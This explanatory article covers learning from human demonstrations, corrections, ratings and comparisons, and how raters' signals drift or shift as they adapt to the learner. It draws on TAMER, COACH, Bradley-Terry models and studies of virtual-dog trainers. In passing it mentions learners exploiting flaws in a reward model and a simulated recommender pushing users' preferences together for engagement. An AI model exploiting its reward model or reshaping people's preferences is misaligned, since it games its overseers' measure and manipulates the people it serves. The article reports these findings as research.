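# Learning from human feedback and demonstrations that shift as people adapt to the learner

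## Learning from people, and the assumption that the person does not change

Learning from human feedback and demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or program learns what to do from people's behaviour and judgements, without a programmer's formula for the goal. It suits tasks that people can recognise as done well but cannot easily specify, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the examples given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The robot, program or model in training is the *learner*, and anything a person gives it to learn from is a *human signal*. People who train a learner for hours or weeks change what they show and how they judge, partly in response to what the learner does, but most methods treat the person as a fixed source of signals.

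The running example is an imaginary household where Ruth has a robot that fetches drinks. She spends four weeks teaching it to serve them at a table where her laptop is usually open. She wants drinks kept well clear of the laptop but never states this rule. In week one, she guides the robot's arm through the task. In week two, she lets it run and pushes the gripper aside whenever the mug swings over the keyboard. In week three, she scores each delivery from 1 to 5 on her phone. In week four, she watches two short clips at a time on her phone and picks the one she likes better.

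*CRAFT* (2026) studies nearly the same setting with household robots. In its example, a robot puts down a glass and the household accepts or rejects the placement, without explaining why or judging the places the robot didn't choose. When the layout changes, the robot has to work out whether an old rejection still applies. The household's rule stays the same when the table changes, but Ruth's rule may change too.

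### Four signals

Ruth gives a different signal each week: a demonstration, a correction, a rating, a comparison. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) classifies demonstrations and corrections as instructive, because they show the learner what to do, and ratings and comparisons as evaluative, because they convey only how well it did.

A learner can use demonstrations in two main ways. In behavioural cloning, it copies Ruth by fitting a function from the situations she was in to the actions she took. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that small errors carry the learner into situations Ruth never showed, where its errors compound. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers a goal that would make her actions sensible, then trains itself on that goal. This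 takes far more computation, but an inferred goal is more likely than a memorised route to remain useful if the kitchen is rearranged.

**Corrections**, such as a push on the robot's arm, used to alter only the motion in progress. More recent methods also treat the push as evidence about what the person wants in general. A typical method bends the rest of the planned path smoothly towards the point where Ruth pushed the arm, then treats the bent path as better than the original. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also counts changes to the scene as corrections, as when Ruth slides the laptop out of the way instead of pushing the arm.

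The classic method for learning from **ratings** is TAMER, which Knox and Stone presented in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). The learner learns to predict the score the trainer would give each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest predicted score. It does not plan further ahead, since Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer weighs an action's long-term effects before scoring it.

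**Comparisons** require the least from the person. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and fitted a *reward model*, a function that predicts how good an output or action is, to their judgments. Developers of language models do much the same with pairs of written answers. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they commonly train on rankings and keep absolute scores as extra information, if they collect them at all.

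How much a learner gains from each kind of signal depends on how many signals it has. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave each kind of signal a budget of five queries in a small artificial environment. Demonstrations eliminated the most candidate goals, but with unlimited queries, comparisons eliminated more. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) similarly found that a learner able to choose its queries asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Ruth's four weeks therefore run in a sensible order. But this efficient order also has the learner combine signals from quite different points in the training as though the person giving them had not changed.

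### States, actions and values

The standard terms come from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task done in steps. A *state* s is the situation at one moment, such as the robot being at the counter with a full mug while the laptop is open on the table. An *action* a is something the learner can do in that state. A *policy* π is the learner's rule for choosing actions in each state, usually a set of probabilities. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number for how good that step is, and in Ruth's case it exists only in her mind.

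Since a step can be good now and costly later, three further quantities look ahead. The state value V is the total reward the learner can expect if it starts in s and follows π from there on, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The action value Q is the same total when the learner first takes action a and only then goes back to following π. The *advantage* A is the difference, or how much better an action is than the learner's average behaviour in that state. In symbols, with s′ for the next state and E for the expected value:

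V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in s and following π

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the robot has three options at the counter, and the job ends once it takes one, so the calculation involves no later steps. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Q | A, if the robot picks at random | A, if it goes round 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the mug round the laptop | 3 | +1 | +0.15 |
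| Leave the mug on the counter | 2 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Carry the mug over the laptop | 1 | −1 | −1.85 |

When the robot chooses at random, the average value V is 2. Once it goes round nine times in ten and splits the rest evenly, V rises to 2.85. The advantage A of going round drops from 1 to 0.15 purely because the robot got better, since the Q values and what Ruth wants are unchanged. A trainer whose praise follows Q would praise going round as much as before, while one whose praise follows A would praise it much less. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes COACH, a later alternative to TAMER, as assuming that praise follows A.

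### Two models of the person

To get from signals back to a reward, the learner needs a model of how a person with a given reward would behave. For demonstrations the usual choice is *noisily rational* behaviour (also "Boltzmann-rational"): the person tends to pick the better action, and slips more often when the options are close. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), so that

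P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / [sum of exp(βQ(s, b)) over every available action b]

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With β = 1 and the Q column above, Ruth would demonstrate going round 67% of the time, leaving the mug 24% and going over the laptop 9%. With β = 3 she would go round 95% of the time, and with β = 0 she would choose among the three at random. Only the product βQ matters, so a careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with mild ones can produce the same demonstrations, and the learner cannot tell them apart from these choices alone.

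The learner then uses the model to infer Ruth's values from her behaviour. Suppose it is considering two hypotheses. The true one has the values in the table. Under the rival, she cares mostly about speed and values going over at 3, going round at 2 and leaving the mug at 1. She demonstrates going round, which had a 67% chance under the true hypothesis and 24% under the rival, so the odds shift towards the true one by a factor of about 2.7. Five such demonstrations shift the odds by a factor of about 148. Ramachandran and Amir set out this procedure in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2007. Jeon and colleagues later showed that corrections, comparisons and even switching the robot off can be treated the same way, once one has specified which options the person was implicitly choosing among.

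For comparisons the standard is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each item has a positive strength w, and item i beats item j with probability

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

If three clips of the robot have strengths of 8, 2 and 1, Ruth prefers the strongest to the middle one with probability 8/10, the middle to the weakest with probability 2/3, and the strongest to the weakest with probability 8/9. The odds are 4 to 1, 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, and the first two multiply to give the third. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that this rule for odds alone is enough to derive the formula. Ernst Zermelo found the formula for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again in 1952.

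In a reward model, the logarithm of a clip's strength is its total reward, which turns the formula into noisily rational choice between two options. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until the predicted choices match the actual ones as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every clip's reward changes none of them, and comparisons alone can't determine how good a clip is in absolute terms. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which caps any prediction at 95%. They kept that rate constant throughout the job.

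### The training loop

In some projects people hand over all their signals before the learner starts. The interactive kind works in a loop:

1. The learner acts, following its current policy.
2. The person watches and gives a signal.
3. The learner updates its model of the person's judgement, its policy, or both.
4. It acts again, and what the person sees this time is partly a product of the signals she gave before.

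The loop can run at very different speeds. In TAMER it runs at every time step. If the trainer has given a score since the last step, the program moves its predicted score part of the way toward hers. Then it picks the action with the highest predicted score. If the trainer was silent, the program learns nothing, since she may be distracted or already satisfied.

Christiano and colleagues collected human judgments and refitted the reward model while the learner was acting. Contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, at three to five seconds a pair, which took 30 minutes to 5 hours in total. Each refit used the comparisons collected up to that point. Collecting comparisons throughout training, instead of all at the start, improved the results and kept the learner from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

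With language models, this cycle takes weeks. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers judgements in weekly batches for six weeks. Developers want judgements of text from the model in training or closely related models, because models write differently and judgements of one model's text carry over less well to another. Raters on a long project therefore see the outputs change as the model does, much as Ruth sees her robot change.

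### The two assumptions

A person gives a signal h on some item x, such as a clip or a delivery. In general, the probability of h given x could also depend on the time t and on the learner's policy at that time, written P_t(h | x, π_t). Most methods use P(h | x) instead, which makes two assumptions. *Constancy* is the assumption that the person's rule for giving signals stays the same over time. *Independence from the learner* is the assumption that the rule does not depend on the learner's current behavior.

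Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the expert's policy does not change over time or depend on anything the expert did or saw earlier. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, note that standard inverse reinforcement learning tends to make the same assumption. Papers more often leave unstated the assumption that the person's behavior does not depend on the learner. Zhang and colleagues point it out in TAMER, which treats a score as a judgment of the action alone.

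The assumptions can fail separately. If Ruth scores carelessly late in the evening because she is tired, constancy fails even though the robot did not cause the change. If she always scores a delivery against what the robot usually manages, independence fails even though her habit may be steady. Both look the same to the learner, because in each case the same delivery gets a different score. The next section sorts these changes by cause.

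There were good reasons for these assumptions. If the person does not change, the probability of a set of demonstrations is the product of their individual probabilities, which allowed the multiplication to 148 to 1 above. Ramachandran and Amir recommend their exponential formula partly because it is "easy to reason with". A fixed rule also makes modelling a person an ordinary supervised learning problem, where old examples stay valid and more data always helps. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect reward, has a well-defined best policy only if the reward stays fixed.

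Assuming that people do not change also has a practical benefit, because an unchanging person is easy to simulate. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their tests with an artificial judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Such judges are inexpensive and repeatable, but a method can do well with them without being tested on a rater whose judgments change over time.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, both warn that the learned reward is *non-stationary*, or changing over time, because the program keeps refitting it. Christiano and colleagues chose their training algorithms with that in mind, but they assumed that the person giving feedback had a constant error rate.

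Lindner and El-Assady call static models of people unrealistic, but concede that simple models are used mainly because they keep learning tractable, and that more realistic ones will probably make it harder. When Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2009, they already suspected that a trainer's scoring is "a moving target", because people expect more as the learner improves. They had not tested this, but *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) has since reported that real raters' scores were inconsistent over the course of training. Knox and Stone's remedy was a learning algorithm that could follow such changes in small steps. It would track Ruth's scores, but could not tell whether she had changed her mind about the laptop or had got used to a better robot.

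## The different ways a human signal changes during training

On the Monday of week three, Ruth rates one of the robot's deliveries 4 out of 5. On Saturday, she rates an identical delivery 3. To interpret the two scores, the learner has to identify what changed in Ruth.

The usual model has no place for such a change. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as y = f(H, x, ε), so that feedback y depends on a fixed human H, the item x and random noise ε. They consider this wrong, partly because people behave differently over time and in different contexts, and they propose a version with an extra term for context. For one person, that term can cover five things that move:

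h = f(x, c, m, k, b, g, ε)

Here c is Ruth's condition, m her belief about the robot's current policy, k her knowledge of the task, b her standard and g her goal. The simpler P(h | x) is safe to use only while all five stay constant.

### Five things that can move

*Condition* is anything that affects how accurately Ruth turns a judgement into a signal, such as tiredness, attention and practice with the phone app or the robot's arm. Late in the evening she taps 3 for everything. In week one her demonstrations are shaky because she isn't used to the weight of the arm. Casper and colleagues note that developers often pay raters per example, which gives them a reason to hurry. In the noisily rational model, a worse condition appears as a lower β: Ruth goes round the laptop less often, although her preferences haven't changed.

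*Belief about the policy* is what Ruth thinks the robot usually does at the moment. She can't see its policy directly, so she has to estimate it by watching, as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Her estimate can be wrong or out of date. If the robot has carried mugs over the keyboard all week, leaving one on the counter looks like progress and she gives it a 4, but she gives the same action a 2 if the robot has been reliably going around the keyboard.

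*Knowledge* is what Ruth believes about which actions lead to which results. When she finds out that the gripper slips on a full mug, she starts marking down close passes that she used to think harmless, though she wants a dry laptop as much as before.

*Standard* is the level of quality she counts as acceptable. Suppose she cares only about clearance, gives 3 points to a delivery that just meets her standard, and adds a point for every further 10 cm. With a standard of 20 cm, passes at 30 and 40 cm score 4 and 5. If her standard rises to 30 cm, they score 3 and 4. Their order stays the same, so her comparisons between them would not change.

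Ruth's standard and her belief about her robot are easy to mix up, since either can lower her scores as the robot improves. Her standard applies to any robot, so it would still affect her score for a clip if she didn't know which robot had made it. Her belief about her own robot would have little effect on that score.

Her *goal* is how she would rank the possible outcomes if she knew all their consequences. In week four she decides that having her tea within reach of her typing hand is worth an occasional spill. She now prefers the close pass to the wide one, so her comparisons reverse. If she had bought a waterproof keyboard instead, her comparisons might also have reversed, but her goal would have been the same, because the only change would be that spills no longer did damage.

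It is hard to tell from choices alone whether a person's goals or knowledge have changed. Someone who has just discovered that the gripper slips makes the same choices as someone who has just started to care about spills. Telling Ruth that an engineer has fixed the gripper would help distinguish the two, because her caution should fade only if it came from knowing that the gripper slipped.

### Drift from outside and shifts the learner causes

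*Exogenous drift* is change in the signal that the learner did not cause, and *endogenous shift* is change that its behaviour caused. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether Ruth's signals would have changed in the same way if the robot had behaved differently. Each of the five can change for either reason.

| What moves | Exogenous drift | Endogenous shift |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Ruth scores deliveries after a long day at work | The robot's dull, repetitive deliveries make her stop watching closely |
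| Belief about the policy | A neighbour tells her, wrongly, that the latest update made the robot clumsy | She sees it go round the laptop ten times in a row |
| Knowledge | She reads that sugary drinks do more damage than water | The robot takes a route behind her chair that she hadn't thought of |
| Standard | She sees a better robot at a friend's house | A month of clean deliveries makes clean deliveries seem ordinary |
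| Goal | She starts working nights and wants quiet more than speed | The robot keeps bringing green tea and she comes to prefer it |

Whether a change is exogenous sometimes depends on how the training is set up. Tiredness is exogenous if the app asks for forty scores every evening whatever the robot does, but not if the robot asks for more scores when it is unsure, because then its own behaviour is tiring the person giving them.

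The distinction also matters mathematically. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar distinction among the extra rewards that programmers add to speed up learning. If the extra reward changes only with the training step, adding the step number to each state's description is enough to restore a well-defined decision problem. If it depends on the learner's current policy, the description has to include the learner itself, and a guarantee about that much larger problem does not carry over to the original task. By analogy, a robot could account for Ruth's evening tiredness by recording the time of each score, but the time would help much less if her standard shifted with the robot's own progress.

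An endogenous shift happens in a loop. The robot's policy determines which deliveries Ruth sees, and seeing them changes her condition, beliefs, knowledge, standard or goal. Her next signal reflects the change, the robot updates on it, and the new policy determines what she sees next. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same loop for recommenders, programs that choose which videos or articles a person sees. The recommender picks a list using the history of earlier lists and choices. The user picks an item according to her current preferences, and her internal state, which the recommender can't observe, then changes in a way that depends on the list. Her choice is added to the history, which the recommender uses to pick the next list.

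The policy can also affect the signal without changing the person, by giving her different things to judge. Much apparent drift arises this way.

### What only looks like a change in the person

Suppose Ruth gives wide passes 4.5 on average and close ones 2 throughout training. If the robot goes from passing wide 30% of the time to 80%, her average score rises from 2.75 to 4. Her weekly averages would rise steeply, but her scoring rule, P(h | x), stays the same. The *Unified Framework* makes the same distinction for rewards, between a rule that someone revises and a fixed rule applied to changing inputs.

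It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a real change in the judge. If Ruth's standard rose while the robot improved, so that wide passes now earned 3.1 and close ones 1.35, her average would still be 2.75 with the robot passing wide 80% of the time. The chart would stay flat even though her score for every kind of delivery had dropped. Averages over whatever the learner currently produces therefore can't show whether the judge's standard has changed, in either direction.

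The learner can also produce outputs unlike anything the person has judged before. If the robot starts sliding mugs along the table on a tray, Ruth has no earlier score for that, so we can't yet tell whether her judgement of it has drifted.

Random noise is the variation left when the same person judges the same item in the same circumstances. Ruth might score one clip 3, 4, 4 and 3 over a single evening. Averaging repeated scores reduces noise because noise has no direction, but averaging scores from before and after a drift gives a number that may not describe her at either time. Repeating a few clips within one sitting measures the noise, and repeating them weeks apart shows whether the average has moved by more than noise alone would produce. The amount of noise can also drift, as when tiredness lowers β.

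Because people disagree, a change in the mix of raters can look like drift. If Ruth scores the deliveries one week and her stricter brother scores them the next, the average falls although neither has changed. People also use the signals differently. Ruth may say nothing when she is satisfied, while her brother may say nothing when he has given up. *Learning Something from Nothing* recommends that learning programs account explicitly for differences in training strategy, and outlines a probabilistic model that covers both feedback and its absence.

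### Three hard cases

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues found this pattern in several earlier studies and offer two competing explanations. The first is that feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning that it varies with how the learner currently behaves. Praise for a good action should then shrink along with the action's advantage as the learner improves. The second is that trainers get tired. Two other possibilities are that trainers approve silently or that the robot no longer does much worth commenting on.

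A *yoked learner*, whose schedule is tied to that of another learner, would help here. Ruth could train a robot that improves while a neighbour trains one that makes deliveries at the same moments but never gets better. Praise should thin out for both robots if the cause is tiredness, but mainly for Ruth's if it is policy-dependence. However, the neighbour may get fed up with a robot that never learns, which would also reduce her praise. MacGlashan and colleagues ran a simpler test, showing people the same step by a virtual dog after different earlier behaviour. The feedback differed, and tiredness can't easily explain why, since everyone had watched the same number of rounds.

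In *How Humans Teach Agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues made the learner choose actions it rated as worse when a trainer's feedback became less frequent. These mistakes can bring the feedback back, which suggests that exhaustion is not the only reason it declines. But a trainer with a fixed rule, who always scolds errors and seldom praises, would respond in the same way. Ruling that out would require comparing feedback on the same action before and after the learner's behaviour changed.

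Suppose a rater scores a chatbot's written answer 4 and, three months later, scores the same answer 3. Her standard may have risen, she may be reading more closely, or she may be tired. She may have seen the answer beside better ones the second time. The company may have changed its instructions to raters. The answer may also have become false, for example if it named an officeholder who has since been replaced.

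Several designs each remove some of these. Shuffling old and new answers afresh for every rater stops the neighbouring answers from favouring one period. *Replayed items* are saved answers that raters judge again without being told, which keeps the item constant. Fresh raters, who have not worked on the project, show whether the work itself changed the original rater. If they give the old answer a 4, something about her three months on the job probably caused the change. If they give it a 3, they may always have been stricter, or the world outside may have changed them too. To tell which, the company would also need scores from fresh raters recruited in the same way at the start.

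*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses data that happened to come close to these designs. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and may vote that both are bad. Over time, visitors did so more often for pairs of models that had not changed. Changes in who was voting can't fully explain this, because the same voters also became harsher. Neither can tiredness or practice on the site, because newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Because the models were anonymous, voters' opinions of particular models had little chance to affect their votes. Unlike in a true replay, however, visitors kept writing new questions, so Chen and colleagues had to control statistically for factors such as language and difficulty.

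The remaining explanations are a higher standard or closer reading. In Chen and colleagues' model, a voter rejects both answers when neither reaches her threshold. More rejections can mean that her threshold rose or that she notices more flaws, and the votes alone don't show which. They suggest using answers with known flaws, since a closer reader should catch more of them. They also propose exposing people to stronger or weaker AI and then having everyone rate the same saved pairs. That would test the most obvious cause, better models elsewhere. If the model being rated never changed, a rise in rejections caused by other models would be exogenous drift, even though it came from AI.

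In the last case, a recommender keeps showing a user cooking videos, and after six months she watches little else. The recommender may have changed her taste, which would be an endogenous shift in her goal. But she might have taken up cooking anyway. Or she may always have liked cooking videos, and the recommender was slow to detect it, in which case only the learner changed. She may also watch them because little else is on offer. Showing her the same varied list at the start and again at the end would control for that last possibility.

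To tell the others apart, a researcher could pair two users at random and show the second exactly what the recommender chose for the first, regardless of what the second clicks. If the second user also comes to like cooking videos, exposure alone can create the taste. If only the first does, the recommender more probably found a taste that the first user already had or was already developing.

Carroll and colleagues define *natural* preference shifts as those a user would undergo with a recommender that picks at random, which they use to approximate having no recommender. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, while under random recommendations they stayed more spread out. Because the users were artificial, this demonstrates the method but doesn't show how strongly real recommenders shift real people's preferences.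 Random videos also influence users, and few people would otherwise spend six months watching them. And since nobody observes preferences directly, Carroll and colleagues have to assume a rule for how preferences produce choices. If that rule is wrong, a user who has merely started clicking carelessly may look like one whose tastes have changed.

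## Praise and criticism that depend on how the learner is doing

Ruth's feedback is policy-dependent when she scores the same delivery differently because her idea of what the robot usually does has changed. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback this way, then designed a learning algorithm that accounts for it.

### The dog experiment

In one experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, trained a virtual dog on a grid of tiles. The dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Each person read that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw an example of each. A bad dog walks straight across the green tiles. An alright dog avoids them but takes a detour, going left, then up, then over to the goal. A good dog takes the shortest route that stays off the green.

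After each step the dog took, the person moved a slider with labels including a mild electric shock, scolding, doing nothing, praise and treats. MacGlashan and colleagues converted the slider's position into a number from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. Each person watched three rounds, and in the first two the dog behaved badly for one group, alright for another and well for the rest. In the last round every dog took the detour, regardless of the person's feedback. Everyone therefore rated the same first step from the same starting tile, and only the dog's earlier behaviour differed between groups.

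| Dog in the first two rounds | Mean score for the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the detour, while people who had watched an alright or a good dog tended to criticise it. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both). The evidence that the bad-dog group gave praise on average is weaker, since it is significant only in a one-sided test. Half of that group gave 24 or more, but the mean was 9.8, so the other half must have averaged below zero. Some people therefore criticised the detour even from a dog that had been trampling the green tiles.

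Neither version of the paper gives the number of participants. The means, spreads and test results would fit very roughly 15 to 20 people per group, but that is only a back-calculation. With groups that small, the 7.5-point difference between the alright dog and the good dog means little.

The result contradicts the assumption behind most earlier algorithms that a score reflects the action alone. It doesn't show why the scores differ. People may have judged the step against their view of the dog's habits, or the step may have looked better simply because two terrible rounds came just before it, which would affect even people with no view of the dog's habits. One could separate the two explanations by telling people that the bad rounds came from a different dog and seeing whether the detour still gets praise. The experiment also covers only a single step on a tiny grid, by a dog that ignored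 its trainers.

### Three training strategies and the advantage

Professional animal trainers learn to vary their feedback on purpose, depending on how the learner is doing. MacGlashan and colleagues took three techniques from behaviour analysis, the study of how consequences shape behaviour, and showed that all three follow from giving feedback equal to the advantage, A = Q − V.

Suppose a learner in some state can choose among three actions with Q values of 0, 6 and 10. Assume it already acts optimally in every other state, so these values don't change when its policy in this state does. V is then the average of the three values, weighted by how often the learner picks each action. The table gives the advantage of each action for four learners.

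| | Always picks the worst (V = 0) | Half worst, half best (V = 5) | Always picks the middle (V = 6) | Always picks the best (V = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action (Q = 0) | 0 | −5 | −6 | −10 |
| Middle action (Q = 6) | +6 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| Best action (Q = 10) | +10 | +5 | +4 | 0 |

*Diminishing returns* means praising a good action less and less as the learner adopts it. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and the worst 0, and the learner picks the best with probability p, starting at p = 0, and the worst otherwise. Its expected value is V = 10p, so the advantage of the best action is 10(1 − p). This is 10 at the start, 1 when the learner picks the best action 90% of the time, and 0 when it always does. Fading praise saves the trainer effort, and she never has to announce that training is over because her feedback has faded out by then.

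*Differential feedback* means matching the strength of the reaction to the size of the improvement or decline. The advantage does this by definition, since it is the difference between an action's value and the learner's current average. For example, a learner that always picks the worst action gets +6 for trying the middle one and +10 for trying the best. Stronger reactions direct the learner toward the changes that matter most.

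With *policy shaping*, the trainer rewards a mediocre action while it is still a step up, and punishes it once the learner can do better. The middle action earns +6 if the learner always picks the worst, and −4 if it always picks the best. The sign flips when the learner's average passes 6. A trainer who works this way can always point the learner towards something a little better than what it does now, without waiting for a perfect performance. (An unrelated learning algorithm has the same name.)

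### How well the advantage fits what people did

In the dog experiment, the formula predicts a different reaction to the detour for each type of dog. An alright dog always takes the detour, so the detour is its average behavior and should get 0. A good dog that takes the detour is doing worse than usual, so it should get the harshest reaction. A bad dog that takes it is doing better than usual, so it should get praise, provided the trainer expects the dog to keep going around the green tiles after that first step.

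People gave the expected praise, but they gave the alright dog −18.3 instead of the expected zero, a reliable difference (p < 0.01). The good dog did not get the harshest feedback either, though the difference between its feedback and the alright dog's could be due to chance.

A cruder rule fits better, in which people mark the detour down for not being the shortest route, whichever dog takes it, and add a bonus if the dog has just improved. The alright dog then gets plain criticism of about −18, the bad dog gets the same criticism plus about 28 points for improving, and the good dog gets the criticism with no bonus. Alternatively, people may have scolded the alright dog harder because it had already ignored two rounds of criticism, and forgiven the good dog for what looked like a slip. The three averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

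In an earlier, longer study, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people trained one virtual dog over eight game days to walk along a garden path to a door without entering the garden. The researchers fixed the dog's moves in advance. It always moved at random on the first two days, did so 45% of the time on the third and 10% of the time on the fourth and fifth, and made no mistakes on the sixth and seventh. People's praise for correct steps shrank from the third day on, consistent with diminishing returns. But it stayed positive even when the dog made no mistakes and its correct steps had an advantage of 0.

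The eighth day is a stronger test of whether people's feedback equals the advantage. The dog walked in a loop, along part of the path and back through the garden to where it started. People could give each step a score from −1 to 1. The scores for the six steps added up to +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave a positive total. Feedback equal to the advantage could not produce this. The advantage of a step is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the true reward. Over a loop, each state's V is added once and subtracted once, so when γ is close to 1 the V terms almost cancel and essentially only the true rewards are left. A walk through the flowerbeds that ends where it began has no positive true reward. This argument assumes that the trainer's view of the dog doesn't change during those six steps, which is reasonable after a week of watching it.

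People's feedback tapers but levels off at a positive value. People also differ a good deal. In a companion experiment, Ho and colleagues had 39 people score single steps by 24 dogs. Seventeen of them praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another seventeen praised any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the door.

Tapering may not be a teaching technique that people use by instinct. Knox and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They told some people that the learner was learning from their feedback, and let others believe they were only critiquing a recording. This made little difference to how often people gave feedback or how much a learner gained from it. People who are only commenting may also stop remarking on a performance once it becomes routine. Whatever the motive, tapering can hurt a learner that isn't designed for it. MacGlashan and colleagues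 mention a program that learned from people's reactions in an online chat room, whose designers reported difficulties as the reactions became less frequent.

### COACH: the trainer as critic

Many reinforcement learning programs have an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates how much better or worse each step turned out than expected. The program uses that estimate to adjust the actor. The critic's estimate, r + γV(s′) − V(s), equals the advantage on average. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if people's feedback already resembles the advantage, the trainer can replace the critic. They called the resulting algorithm Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH.

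Let θ stand for the numbers that determine the policy, f for the trainer's feedback and α for the size of the learning step. After each action the program changes θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from becoming more likely just because the trainer sees them more often.

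If a learner picks each of the three actions worth 0, 6 and 10 a third of the time, V is 5.33 and the best action has an advantage of +4.67. With the kind of policy and the step size (α = 0.05) from MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations, a single score of +4.67 raises the probability of the best action from 33% to about 39%.

A real robot acts many times a second, and its trainer reacts late and only now and then. The version for this situation, Real-time COACH, works as follows:

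1. The robot chooses an action from its current policy and carries it out.
2. The program adds up any feedback the trainer has given since the last step. Several quick button presses count as one larger score.
3. The program updates an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of how θ would have to change to make recent actions more likely. It multiplies the old trace by a number λ between 0 and 1, and adds the entry for the action the robot took d steps ago. The lag d is there because people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react.
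4. It changes θ by α times the feedback times the trace. If the trainer gave no feedback, the policy stays as it is.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and they set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The trainer had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. For +1 and −1 they used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit in about 0.45 seconds, so the feedback applied mainly to what the robot had just done. For +4 they used λ = 0.9999, which halves the credit in nearly four minutes, so one press could reward a whole sequence of actions.

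The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, each in under two minutes. One was taught with a form of lure training, another technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and pressed +4 when it got there. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. This is good evidence that the algorithm can learn from such techniques, but the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, so it is weak evidence that ordinary people would use them.

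### What the convergence result requires

The convergence in the algorithm's name requires the trainer's feedback to equal, on average, Q(s, a), or Q(s, a) minus a number that depends only on the state. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), meets this condition because V depends only on the state. The average update then follows the slope of the learner's expected total reward, and the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve.

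Subtracting the same number from the trainer's score for every action in a state doesn't change the learner's average update. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so the learner can't make them all more or less likely at once, and the effects of the subtraction cancel.

This makes the condition less strict than it looks. Ruth can only estimate the robot's policy, so her feedback will never equal the advantage exactly. But if she expects too much of the robot in some state, she marks down every action there by the same amount. That error cancels out on average, so it makes learning noisier without sending it in the wrong direction. An error about one particular action does not cancel. The dog experiment compares the groups on a single step, so we can't tell from it which kind of error its participants made. Their −18.3 may reflect general severity, which COACH would tolerate,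 or a particular dislike of the detour, which might distort what COACH learns.

Evidence on how well people judge a learner's policy is mixed. In the eight-day experiment, people also rated the dog's ability after each day, and their ratings closely tracked its true reliability, with an average correlation of 0.93. Their ratings of its improvement from one day to the next were nearly as accurate, at 0.85. However, that dog went from acting randomly to acting perfectly on one small board that everyone could see in full.

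In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) analysed data from 280 people who corrected a program that collected coloured balls on a grid with lava tiles. After each of five rounds, the system proposed whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the person's corrections, and most participants chose whether to accept it. Participants were told that an update could make things worse.

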